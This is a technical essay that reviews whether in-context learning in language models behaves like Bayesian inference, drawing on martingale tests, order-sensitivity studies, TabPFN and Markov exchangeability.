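Internet text was not generated by drawing tasks from a prior. The first part of the log-loss argument still applies, so there is good reason to expect a large, well-trained base model to approximate the conditional probabilities of its corpus. The second part requires treating the corpus as a mixture over latent tasks, and there are too many ways to do this for natural text. The latent task could be a document's topic, its author, its genre, the format of a list, or all of these together. Each document could even count as its own task, in which case the claim that the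 model infers the task means only that it predicts the document.

The findings on task diversity are hard to apply to language models for the same reason. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. A language model might be far above the threshold for common kinds of task and far below it for rare ones, but we can't tell without a way to count tasks. The threshold is also known only for small networks and simple problems, and it changes with network size.

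Predictive Monte Carlo faces a practical version of the problem. A language model can generate long texts from an empty prompt, but a finished essay, unlike a finished sequence of coin tosses, has no obvious quantity to compute from it. Aswadi and colleagues say they do not know whether the method transfers to large language models. Even if a language model were asked to continue a list of coin tosses, there would be no true prior to check the result against, so a mismatch like the one on new regression tasks would go unnoticed.

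Researchers can therefore compare a network's predictions with a known prior only when the network was trained on artificial data. Tests of a language model have to use properties that Bayesian predictions have under any prior, such as the martingale property.

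## Do language models pass the martingale test?

A forecaster who thinks the order of some coin tosses carries no information has no reason to expect heads more on the next toss than on the one after it. Their forecasts should therefore satisfy the martingale property, which requires the forecast for a later observation, averaged over the possible outcomes in between, to equal the forecast for the next one. A Bayesian with any prior over the coin's bias satisfies this property.

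### From exchangeability to the martingale property

In an exchangeable sequence, swapping two neighbouring observations leaves the probability unchanged. After a history x₁…xₙ, this means

P(x₁…xₙ, a, b) = P(x₁…xₙ, b, a)

Now add up both sides over every possible b. The left side becomes the probability that a follows the history immediately, and the right side the probability that a comes one place later. Dividing both by the probability of the history gives

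P(xₙ₊₁ = a | x₁…xₙ) = P(xₙ₊₂ = a | x₁…xₙ)

and the same argument works for any later position. By the law of total probability, the right side is also the average of the forecasts the model would make after seeing one more observation:

Σ_b P(xₙ₊₁ = b | x₁…xₙ) · P(xₙ₊₂ = a | x₁…xₙ, b)

Each new observation may move the forecast, but the expected move is zero, which is the defining feature of a martingale.

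The chain rule gives every language model a coherent distribution over strings, so the law of total probability always holds and only the equality between positions can fail. A model that fails the test is still coherent over strings, but it treats some positions differently from others, which is inconsistent with any prior over biases.

Passing the test does not establish exchangeability. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/2, moves to 2/3 if the first toss is a head or 1/3 if it is a tail, and ignores every later toss. The martingale property holds because the average of 2/3 and 1/3 is 1/2, and the forecast never moves after the first toss. But two orderings of the same results have different probabilities. Head-tail-head has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/9, while tail-head-head has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. The martingale property guarantees a weaker condition, that the sequence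 becomes exchangeable in the long run. In this example, it is exchangeable from the second toss onwards.

### Two rules after one head

After one head, the forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the next toss is a head the forecast rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail the forecast falls to 1/2. The forecast for the toss after next is therefore

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

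and the rule passes.

Another rule gives a probability of 0.7 to a repeat of the last toss. After one head it forecasts 0.70 for the next toss, but for the one after that it forecasts

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

so it fails. Further ahead its forecasts are 0.532, 0.513 and so on towards 1/2.

If the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, then before any toss, this rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 at every position, so a test that started from an empty prompt and compared only average forecasts would miss the failure. To detect it, the test must also check how each generated toss depends on the one before.

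The repeating rule would be the right one for a source whose outcomes tend to persist, such as wet and dry days. Its failure on the martingale test rules out a prior over the biases of independent tosses, but a model that follows the rule could still have a prior over sources in which order matters.

### The drug trial and the three statistics

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) turned the martingale property into a set of tests for language models. Their motivating example is a trial with 100 patients, half of whom take a new headache drug and half ibuprofen. The outcome is whether a patient is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, the company puts the first 50 results in a prompt and has a language model generate the other 50 patients one by one. It repeats this many times and continues the trial if the new drug does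 well enough on average.

The generated patients contain no new information about the drug. If adding them to the prompt changes the forecast for a real patient on average, the company's decision depends partly on an artefact of the simulation. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

In the experiments, the prompt stated that the data were independent draws from one source, named the type of source, and listed n observations. The model then continued the list with m more values. The experimenters repeated this to get many paths and computed three statistics from them.

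The first is the average value in the first half of the generated paths minus the average in the second half. For coin flips, this is the difference in the proportion of heads. For draws from a normal distribution, they also compared the averages of the squared values. If the martingale property holds, the expected difference is zero.

The second is the average of

zᵢ × (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ)

over the generated values z. It measures whether a value is more closely tied to its immediate successor than to the value k steps later, and its expected value should also be zero. The repeating rule shows why both statistics are useful. In a long path from that rule, 35% of neighbouring pairs are two heads, but only 29% of pairs two places apart are. The second statistic is then about 0.06 for k = 2, even though the first averages zero if the path starts from an empty prompt.

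The third statistic measures uncertainty. Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's bias from each generated path and took the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the bias shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If the generated paths grow in proportion to the prompt length n, the interquartile range should fall roughly as 1/√n, so a prompt four times as long should halve it.

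They compared the first two statistics with those of a reference Bayesian model, which had a uniform prior for coins and a very broad prior for the mean of the normal distribution. They simulated 300 sets of paths from this model and counted a language model as deviating if its statistic fell outside the range that held 95% of the simulated values. The choice of prior made little difference. In one of the coin experiments, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours tails moved the limits of this range by about 0.0001.

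### What the models did

Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3 (2.7 and 170 billion parameters) were base models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were post-trained to follow instructions. The coins had biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the normal distributions had means of −1, 0 and 1 and a variance of 1. Each patient record showed whether the patient had a fever and whether they had a fictitious disease, whose probability was 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without. Each test used 200 paths for coins and normal draws, and 80 for patient records.

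| Data | Observed (n) | Generated (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, short paths | 20, 50 or 100 | n/2 | Most models inside the limits; GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 often outside |
| Coins, long paths | 20, 50 or 100 | 2n | Deviations more frequent |
| Coins, very long paths | 100 | 1,000 | Llama 2 and Mistral, the only models tested, drift strongly towards heads |
| Normal draws, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All models tested deviate clearly except GPT-3.5 |
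| Normal draws, mean 0 | 20, 50 or 100 | n/2 | Models often inside the limits |
| Patient records | 80 (100 in the appendix) | 40 (50 in the appendix) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviate |

The results for a mean of 1 resembled those for a mean of −1. Draws from a normal distribution are harder for a language model than coin tosses because a number such as 1.3 takes several tokens.

GPT-3.5, the only model that passed with a mean of −1, did not match the reference model either. The values it generated had a variance of 0.711. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 but is unsure of the mean must expect a variance above 1, so the model had not used part of its prompt. The martingale test cannot detect this kind of error, because a forecaster can be wrong about the spread of the data without drifting.

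For the third statistic, Falck and colleagues used fair coins and short paths, where the models came closest to passing the first two tests. As prompts grew longer, the spread shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral, but more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident in prompts with few tosses. Only a prior strongly concentrated near the true bias could explain that confidence, but such a prior would also keep the spread small in long prompts, and GPT-3.5's spread there was too large. Falck and colleagues make a similar argument about Llama 2, a base model. They argue that a prior that explained its wide spread in long prompts would have made its spread in short prompts much larger than it was. These arguments are informal, but they count against any single prior over biases, not just the reference prior.

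The two post-trained models generally did worst, apart from GPT-3.5's pass on normal draws. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have made the models less Bayesian, citing the contrast between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3. If so, pretraining makes models more Bayesian than the post-trained models' failures suggest. But this was not a controlled comparison of one model before and after instruction tuning. GPT-4's interface also labelled user input and model output differently, so the experimenters had to use a different procedure, moving each generated value into the user's part of the prompt before asking for the next.

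They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases, and separately on 5,000 sequences of patient records. This brought the model closer to satisfying the martingale property, but it still failed some of the tests.

### Do these results falsify the Bayesian hypothesis?

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. The results do rule out exact Bayesian inference over independent draws, since one clear violation of the martingale property is enough. But Falck and colleagues also say that a pretrained model can at best approximate Bayesian learning, so the important questions are how large the violations are and where they occur.

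Long paths are a severe test for any approximation. If a model has a probability p of lapsing at each step, the probability of at least one lapse in m steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 1%, this is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. Falck and colleagues make this argument themselves, which is why they concentrate on short paths and remove outlying ones. But lapses in random directions would tend to cancel over 200 paths, so the consistent drift towards heads in Llama 2 and Mistral requires a systematic bias.

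Passing the test on short paths is weak evidence that a model satisfies the martingale property, because the short test has little power. With 200 paths of a fair coin, chance can make the proportion of heads differ between the two halves by about 2.8 percentage points when m = 25, but by only 1.4 points when m = 100. Suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior but overstates the probability of heads by a fixed amount at every step. The surplus heads enter the prompt as evidence, so the forecast drifts upwards. After 50 observed tosses, half of them heads, the overstatement would have to be about 3 points for the average drift to reach the 1.4-point limit on the long path, and about 15 points to reach the 2.8-point limit on the short path. Most models pass on short coin paths, but this rules out only a large drift.

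A violation shows that the model does not treat the tosses as exchangeable, even though the prompt says they are independent. Such a model can still condition correctly under a different latent task. The repeating rule does so for a source whose outcomes tend to repeat, which makes it a counterexample to Falck and colleagues' claim that such a model is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". A base model might likewise give some weight to the possibility that a person made up the list, in which case the order would be informative.

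This defence makes the claim that a model is Bayesian empty unless it limits what the latent tasks may be. The more interesting claim is that a model learns from independent examples roughly as a Bayesian would. The best evidence against it comes from the normal draws with a mean of −1, where every base model tested deviated clearly even though the paths were short. Apart from the slow shrinking of Llama 2's spread, the coin results for the larger base models are compatible with a rough approximation to Bayesian learning that gets worse as the path grows.

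In the first two tests, Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data before generating each path, so their statistics already average over different orderings of the data. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses this kind of averaging to defend the Bayesian reading, and the next section discusses that defence.

### Later models

All the models in these experiments are now old, and there appears to be no published rerun of the coin, normal and patient-record tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), had a model answer the same multiple-choice question up to 100 times in one continuous list, and tracked the probability the model gave to each option. It used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B, so its results cover only post-trained models.

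On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Starting the list with five answers drawn from separate, ordinary queries removed most of the early shift. Fine-tuning the two smaller models to make their early forecasts match their later ones also removed most of it.

Kim and colleagues describe the early drift as a passing phase before the model reaches a stable belief, but they note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property, not sufficient. The repeating rule is again an example of stable averages without the martingale property. Its average forecasts settle at 1/2 within a few tosses, but individual forecasts keep jumping between 0.7 and 0.3.

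There are two further reasons for caution. First, the models were prompted to draw every answer independently and ignore their earlier answers. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would pass by never changing its forecast, so the experiment does not test learning from examples. Second, without the starting answers, the distribution from Llama's lists picked the right option for only 50% of commonsense questions, against 78% when Llama answered the question directly. This makes it hard to treat the distribution from the lists as what the model believed.

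*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same name for a different test, which measures whether a model's initial confidence in a claim predicts how that confidence will change as the model reasons. A Bayesian's initial confidence should not predict the change. The test tracks confidence in one proposition during reasoning, not forecasts for successive observations, so its results are evidence about a different kind of prior.

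### TabPFN, a network trained on an explicit prior

TabPFN is a network trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction. If it also violates the martingale property, then a violation in a language model is weaker evidence that the model has no prior. TabPFN's developers trained it on synthetic tables. For each table, they drew a data-generating process from an explicit prior, then drew rows from that process. Given the rows of a new table, TabPFN predicts the missing label of another row. Minimising log loss on such data should bring its predictions close to the posterior predictive distribution.

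TabPFN's architecture ignores the order of the rows, so it passes any shuffling test automatically, but it can still fail the martingale test. The forecaster from the first section gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.9 after one head and 0.5 after one tail. This forecaster fails the martingale test because the average forecast for the second toss is 0.7, which differs from the initial 0.5.

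*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) inspected TabPFN's forecasts as it extended tables with its own predictions. The forecasts departed from the martingale property and from a relaxed version of it, though the paper describes the departures as subtle and the inspection as preliminary. *Position* (2025), a position paper on networks of this type, reports that the spread of their forecasts shrinks slightly over the first few generated steps and then stabilises. Together, these results are modest evidence that such networks violate the martingale property.

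Researchers disagree about what to do with such a network. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) use TabPFN only for the first forecast, then update it with a separate formula that satisfies the martingale property exactly. They cite the violations that Falck and colleagues found and the computation needed to run the network at every step. Ng and colleagues use TabPFN at every step. They found that the estimates from its generated tables stabilized, and that the resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true values about as often as they should.

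Ng and colleagues argue that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary for useful measures of uncertainty. A simulation can indeed converge without it, but the resulting distribution may disagree with the network's forecasts. After one head, the repeating rule forecasts heads with probability 0.7, while the proportion of heads in its simulated paths always converges to 1/2. Under the martingale property, the average of the simulated long-run frequencies must equal the current forecast, which is why we can read those frequencies as a posterior over biases.

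### Weaker conditions

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, ask how much drift a network can have before this kind of inference breaks down. Let bₖ be the expected change in the forecast at step k, given everything before it. The conditions form a sequence from strict to loose:

| Condition | What it requires of the drift bₖ |
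|---|---|
| Martingale | Zero at every step |
| Quasi-martingale | The expected sizes of the drifts, ignoring their signs, have a finite sum |
| Signed condition | The sum of all drifts still to come, with their signs, tends to zero |

The last two conditions differ when the drift at step k is +1/k for even k and −1/k for odd k. The absolute values sum to infinity, but the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the signed condition holds.

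The signed condition helps to ensure that forecasts converge. With further conditions on how fast the drift fades, Fortini and colleagues prove that the posterior for the limit is approximately normal. Its centre is the current forecast, and they estimate its variance from the past changes Δₖ in the forecast as

(1/n²) × Σ k²Δₖ²

where the sum runs over the n observations. For a coin with a uniform prior, the change at step k is the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the previous forecast, divided by k + 2. The formula therefore gives roughly θ(1 − θ)/n, which is the correct posterior variance for large n.

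They tested the conditions on two small transformers trained from scratch on tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases, one for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. Because each toss has only two possible outcomes, they could calculate the drift exactly from the network's forecasts. Both networks were consistent with the signed conditions, although the less-trained one showed some remaining bias. Both drifted too much to meet the stricter quasi-martingale condition needed for an earlier version of the theorem, even though their only task was to predict coin tosses. Aswadi and colleagues nevertheless recovered a nearly correct prior from a network trained on the same kind of source.

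Tests of the quasi-martingale conditions on TabPFN were inconclusive because simulation noise obscured the drift. For the same reason, Fortini and colleagues did not test the signed conditions on it. The uncertainty ranges from their formula reached or exceeded the intended 95% coverage with 1,000 observations, but this supports the conditions only indirectly.

Given these results, it is unreasonable to expect a language model to satisfy the martingale property exactly. But the weaker conditions are not an adequate replacement test for a prior, because they concern the long run. A forecaster could respond absurdly to its first thousand observations, then stop changing its forecast, and still satisfy the signed condition for convergence. A prior has the most influence on those early forecasts. A more useful test would measure the drift at short range and compare it with the size of the Bayesian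 updates to see whether it is relatively small.

A martingale test does not need a reference Bayesian model. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes one for transformers that choose between actions with uncertain rewards. The test generates many continuations of the same history and checks whether each action's probability changes by zero on average. Those transformers are not language models, but the same design would work for a language model given a list of coin tosses.

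### A check that assumes the model is Bayesian

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, assume rather than test that the language model is exchangeable, or close enough to it, and ask whether its implied Bayesian model suits the task in the prompt. For example, a forecaster certain that every coin is fair passes the martingale test but predicts poorly for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

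To compute their measure, the generative predictive p-value, they first have the model extend the prompt with examples of its own. As in predictive Monte Carlo, a long enough extension approximates a draw of the latent task from the posterior. The model then generates a fresh set of examples from the extended prompt, and their log loss is compared with that of real examples held back from the prompt. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions in which the generated examples have at least as high a loss as the real ones. A low value means that the real examples usually have the higher loss, which suggests that the model can't do the task.

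Jesson and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B on four tasks. The model does well on two of them, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories. It barely beats guessing on the other two, judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The p-value separated the two groups of tasks better than chance at every threshold they tried. For a transformer trained from scratch on numerical data, they compared the p-values with exact Bayesian ones, and the two became closer as the number of generated examples rose from 2 to 100.

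The language experiments generated only 10 examples per extension, which limited the effect of any drift. A simpler version of the measure, which skips the extension and so does not rely on the martingale property, also predicted failure reasonably well, except when there were few examples and the threshold was strict. The p-value's success with Llama 2 is therefore not evidence that the model has an implied prior.

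## Does sensitivity to the order of examples refute the Bayesian reading?

Shuffling the examples in a prompt is a simpler test than generating long continuations. A Bayesian who takes the examples to be independent draws from one latent task gives the same forecast whatever their order. Language models' forecasts change with the order, which rules out exact Bayesian inference over independent examples. Defenders of the Bayesian reading reply that these changes increase log loss only slightly, and that order often carries information in text, so a Bayesian should be sensitive to it.

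### How order enters a transformer

A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average over them. An average does not depend on order, so developers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. The same examples in a different order are then a different input, and the architecture does not guarantee the same forecast.

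Transformers can still be sensitive to order without positional encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that models trained without them were still competitive and still learned to represent position internally. They suspect that this information comes from the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) considers what happens when the first two tokens swap places. In the first layer, every later token still averages over the same set of values. But the token that used to come first now draws on two tokens instead of one, so its output changes. From the second layer on, every later token therefore averages over different values.

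### How large is the effect?

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared shuffling the examples with replacing them. For each model and dataset, they drew 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. Averaged across 15 models, the standard deviation in accuracy was 1.97 percentage points from changing the order and 2.25 points from changing the examples. The order effect ranged from about 1.2 points for Gemma 2 9B to 3.6 for a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek. For GPT-5 nano it was 2.3 points, slightly more than the effect of changing the examples. These order effects persist but are far smaller than the tens of points that early studies reported for GPT-3.

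GPT-5 nano and the DeepSeek models are post-trained, and the results identify the others only by family and size, so they are weak evidence about base models in particular. Accuracy can also miss changes that a Bayesian would consider large. If a new order lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still answers correctly.

The effect of order also depends on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured accuracy over five random orders of the same examples. On ordinary tasks, accuracy varied little between orders when the prompt held many examples, as earlier studies had found. On reasoning tasks, where each example includes a worked solution, the variation grew as examples were added. The reasoning results come from Qwen3 14B, a post-trained model.

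### Putting a price on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order sensitivity refutes exact Bayesian inference and ask how much this departure matters. Five of the six authors work at a company, Hassana Labs, and they have since revised the paper.

They start from the identity behind the log-loss argument for pretraining, applied one step at a time. When the observations come from the reference Bayesian model, the language model's expected extra log loss is KL(b ‖ q), where b is the reference model's forecast for the next observation and q is the language model's. A violation of exchangeability therefore adds to the loss only to the extent that it moves q away from b.

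Next they split the extra loss. Let q_g be the language model's forecast when the examples are in order g, and q̄ the average of these forecasts over all the orders. The reference forecast b is the same for every order, and

average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The term J is the extra log loss from using one order instead of averaging the probabilities across orders. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average probability is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

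Suppose the prompt contains one head and one tail, so that a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.5. An imaginary model gives 0.6 in one order and 0.3 in the other:

| | Forecast of heads | Extra loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tail, then head | 0.60 | 0.0294 |
| Head, then tail | 0.30 | 0.1258 |
| Average of the two losses | | 0.0776 |
| Loss of the averaged forecast | 0.45 | 0.0072 |

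Sensitivity to order adds 0.0704 bits of loss, the difference between the last two rows. This is almost all of the model's extra loss, and the model's averaged forecast is close to the Bayesian one.

Chlon and colleagues then measured both quantities for the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which are post-trained. The models continued sequences of coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, and sequences of four symbols. For coins, the reference forecast was (h + ½)/(n + 1) after h heads in n tosses, which corresponds to a prior with extra weight near biases of 0 and 1. After 256 observations, the results were:

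| Sequence | Model | Extra loss with one order (bits) | Divergence of the averaged forecast (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 7B | 0.020 | 0.0022 |
| Coin tosses | 14B | 0.011 | 0.0010 |
| Four symbols | 7B | 0.039 | 0.0049 |
| Four symbols | 14B | 0.022 | 0.0046 |

The two columns measure KL divergence in opposite directions, but the difference in direction matters little for values this small. Comparing them suggests that the order of examples accounts for roughly 80–90% of the gap between these models and the reference.

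These losses are large compared with a Bayesian's own. A Bayesian who has seen n tosses loses about 0.72/n bits on the next one relative to someone who knows the bias, or about 0.003 bits when n is 256. Adding the 7B model's 0.020 bits gives the loss of a Bayesian who has seen only about 30 tosses. The equivalent for the 14B model is about 50 tosses. The models clearly learn from the sequence, but by this measure they fail to use most of the information in it.

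Before computing the scores in the table, Chlon and colleagues also mixed the model's forecast with a uniform one, which got 1% of the weight. This keeps the probability of each outcome of a coin toss at 0.005 or higher, so the loss on any toss is at most 7.6 bits, even if the model gave the actual outcome almost no probability. They say that the adjusted forecast is not evidence about the model's own probabilities.

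They made no such adjustment for linear regression on single digits, where the gaps were larger. With one input variable, the 7B model's extra loss fell from 0.388 bits after 25 examples to 0.131 after 100. With two, it fell from 0.669 to 0.318.

The effect of order varies a good deal between models. In a test where the prompt contained 3 to 60 passages of evidence for a question, averaging over orders lowered the loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 0.104 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It lowered the loss of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only a tenth as much.

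### Why a low loss does not establish a prior

Feder and Urbanke warn that good average loss alone is not enough to infer Bayesian behaviour. The inference is especially weak for long prompts, where the prior has little influence. After 64 heads in 256 tosses, the raw frequency of heads is 0.250 and the forecast from a uniform prior is 0.252. Even a prior equivalent to 20 extra tosses, half of them heads, gives 0.268, which raises the expected loss by only 0.001 bits if the uniform prior is right. Chlon and colleagues agree that their results at 256 observations cannot settle the question, so they look at shorter prompts.

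There they compared the models' averaged forecasts with the raw frequency, a non-Bayesian alternative. After four coin tosses, the 7B model's averaged forecast was closer to the Bayesian reference than to the frequency by 0.134 bits. The margin fell to 0.007 bits after 16 tosses and vanished by 256. This shows that the model still gives tails some probability after four heads in a row. But any forecaster that keeps some probability for unseen outcomes will beat the raw frequency. A frequency estimate with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail added fitted nearly as well as the Bayesian reference, and for four symbols it sometimes fitted slightly better. That estimate is the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior, so the comparison can't separate Bayesian from non-Bayesian forecasters.

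Averaging over orders can also hide bad forecasts on individual orders. Suppose a forecaster ignores everything except the last toss and gives a 0.99 probability that the next one will repeat it. With 64 heads among 256 tosses, a quarter of the orders end in a head, so the averaged forecast of heads is 0.255, almost exactly the Bayesian answer. With a single order, the same forecaster loses about 1.7 bits per toss on average. The Qwen models are very different from this forecaster, because their single-order losses are low. But "Bayesian in expectation" describes the forecaster very well, so fitting that description is, on its own, little evidence that a model learns.

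The averaged forecast may not correspond to any prior either. For the rule from the previous section, which gives a probability of 0.7 to a repeat of the last toss, the averaged forecast of heads is 0.3 + 0.4 × (proportion of heads so far). If we forecast with this formula, starting from 1/2, head-head-tail has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 and head-tail-head has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. Both sequences have two heads and one tail but their probabilities differ, so the tosses are not exchangeable and no prior over biases produces these forecasts. The averaged rule meets only the first of Fortini and Petrone's two conditions for exchangeability, that forecasts ignore the order of past tosses. *Exchangeable Processes* proves that this condition is enough if the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities are the same wherever in the sequence one starts. The averaged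 rule is not stationary, and there is no reason to assume that a language model is.

Nor does averaging over orders remove the violations of the martingale property that Falck and colleagues found, since their tests already included it.

### Is the positional encoding to blame?

Chlon and colleagues attribute order sensitivity to the positional encoding. They tested this on the base model of Qwen2.5 7B by restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each example, leaving the weights and tokens unchanged. On a prediction task with 16 examples, this reduced the variance between orders by a factor of about 21, but the log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. In a control task where the first example mattered more than the others, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660 nats. The base model therefore uses position information, which some tasks require.

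They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses, with no positional encoding or with one of four common kinds. Without an encoding, the forecasts did not depend on order. They conclude that the failure of exchangeability comes from the encoding, not the architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because they had built these networks to ignore order when there was no encoding. An ordinary language model has a causal mask, which lets order affect its forecasts even without a positional encoding.

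In the networks that did have a positional encoding, the variance between orders was at most about 10⁻⁶, against 5 × 10⁻³ for the Qwen base model with its normal positions. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that a positional encoding allows order sensitivity but doesn't necessarily make it large. When the training data are exchangeable, a network can learn to ignore order almost completely. Qwen was trained on text, where order usually matters, which is probably a large part of why it is more sensitive.

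### A Bayesian for whom order matters

Textbooks often put easy examples before hard ones, and lists are often sorted. A Bayesian whose prior includes such sources would change the forecast if someone shuffled the prompt. This wider sense of "Bayesian" has a precise meaning for sequences in which each item depends on the one before.

*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) replaced exchangeability with a weaker symmetry, now often called Markov exchangeability. A sequence's probability may depend only on its first item and on how many times each transition from one item to the next occurs. For example, head-head-tail-tail-head and head-tail-tail-head-head must have the same probability, because both start with a head and contain each of the four possible transitions once. Head-tail-head-tail-head also has three heads and two tails, but its transitions are different,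 so its probability may differ.

Their theorem concerns recurrent processes, which are certain to return to their starting state infinitely often. Such a process is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains, meaning it behaves as if someone had sampled a table of transition probabilities from a prior and then generated the whole sequence from that table. For coin tosses, the table has two unknown numbers, the probability of heads after a head and the probability of heads after a tail, so the prior is over pairs of numbers instead of a single bias.

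The theorem needs the recurrence condition. *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (Halberstam and Hutchcroft, 2024) gives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on as a counterexample without it. The sequence is Markov exchangeable because no other sequence has the same start and transitions. But a Markov chain that can both stay at 0 and leave it has a fixed probability of staying, so it would sometimes produce more or fewer than two 0s before leaving. De Finetti had suggested a version of the theorem without the condition.

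The rule that repeats the last toss with probability 0.7 is Bayesian in this wider sense. Its prior puts all its weight on one table, with a 0.7 probability of heads after a head and 0.3 after a tail. The rule never learns, because no sequence of tosses can shift that weight to another table.

A Bayesian with a less extreme prior does learn. Fortini and Petrone describe a forecasting rule that keeps a separate count for each state. With uniform priors on both numbers, the probability of heads after a head is

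(times a head has followed a head + 1) / (times anything has followed a head + 2)

and the same formula applies after a tail. After head-tail-head-tail-head, a tail has followed both of the earlier heads, so the forecast of heads is 1/4. After head-head-head-tail-tail, it is 1/3. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a single bias would give 4/7 in both cases. Sensitivity to order is therefore no evidence against Bayesian inference until one has said what the latent tasks are.

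### What is left to test?

The next item could also depend on the last two items, or the last ten. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) covers these cases with k-Markov exchangeability, which uses blocks of k items in place of single items. Larger values of k allow more kinds of order sensitivity. Once k reaches n − 1, the condition places no restriction on sequences of n items, because the opening block and the one remaining transition identify the sequence. If k can be made this large, no forecasts on a prompt of fixed length could count against the Bayesian reading.

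Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, note that any probability law for a sequence has infinitely many Bayesian representations. They propose two requirements for a useful one. Observation must gradually reveal the latent task, and once the task is known, further observation must not improve the forecasts. For a coin of unknown bias, treating the bias as the latent task meets both requirements. Treating the whole law as a single task with prior probability 1 fails the second, because past tosses still help to predict future ones. Treating every complete infinite sequence of tosses as its own task fails the first, because no finite number of tosses reveals the rest. Under a condition that limits how long the past can influence the future, exactly one representation meets both requirements.

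For a fair test, experimenters therefore have to fix the class of latent tasks before they look at the forecasts. For Markov chains, they would compare only orders with the same first item and the same transitions, such as head-head-tail-tail-head and head-tail-tail-head-head. They could also adapt the martingale test. Fortini and Petrone explain that, in a mixture of recurrent Markov chains, the items that come straight after each head form an exchangeable sequence. The forecast for what follows the next head should then equal the average forecast for what follows the head after that. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Chlon and colleagues shuffle examples without preserving the transitions, so they do not test whether the forecasts fit a mixture of Markov chains.

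If order affects the model's answers because it can be informative, it should matter less in long prompts. A Bayesian who gives some weight to ordered sources and some to independent draws should become more confident of independence as randomly arranged examples accumulate. The results on ordinary tasks fit this prediction, but they are weak support, because the effect would also shrink if each position added a small distortion and the distortions averaged out. On reasoning tasks the effect grows with the number of examples, which is harder to explain this way. Worked solutions may build on one another in some prompts, but it is not clear why a Bayesian would become more sensitive to a random order after seeing more of it.

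### Training a model to ignore order

Developers can also try to build exchangeability in. Ye and Namkoong compared three ways of doing so, using transformers trained from scratch on linear regression:

- They shuffled the examples during training, a form of data augmentation.
- They added a penalty to the training loss whenever the forecast for the next observation differed from the forecast for the one after it. This pushes the network directly towards the martingale property.
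- They removed the positional encoding, merged each input and its output into one token, and changed the attention mask to suit.

The third method worked best by a wide margin, using 0.2 million parameters compared with the standard network's 9 million. Removing the positional encoding from the standard network also helped considerably. But the architecture alone did not produce the right prior. With one input variable, the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the one recovered from simulated data was 10.7 when the training sequences had 2 examples and 0.023 when they had 128.

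*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that masks of this kind guarantee only that a forecast does not depend on the order of past observations. A network that uses one can therefore still fail to be exchangeable, as the averaged repeating rule does.

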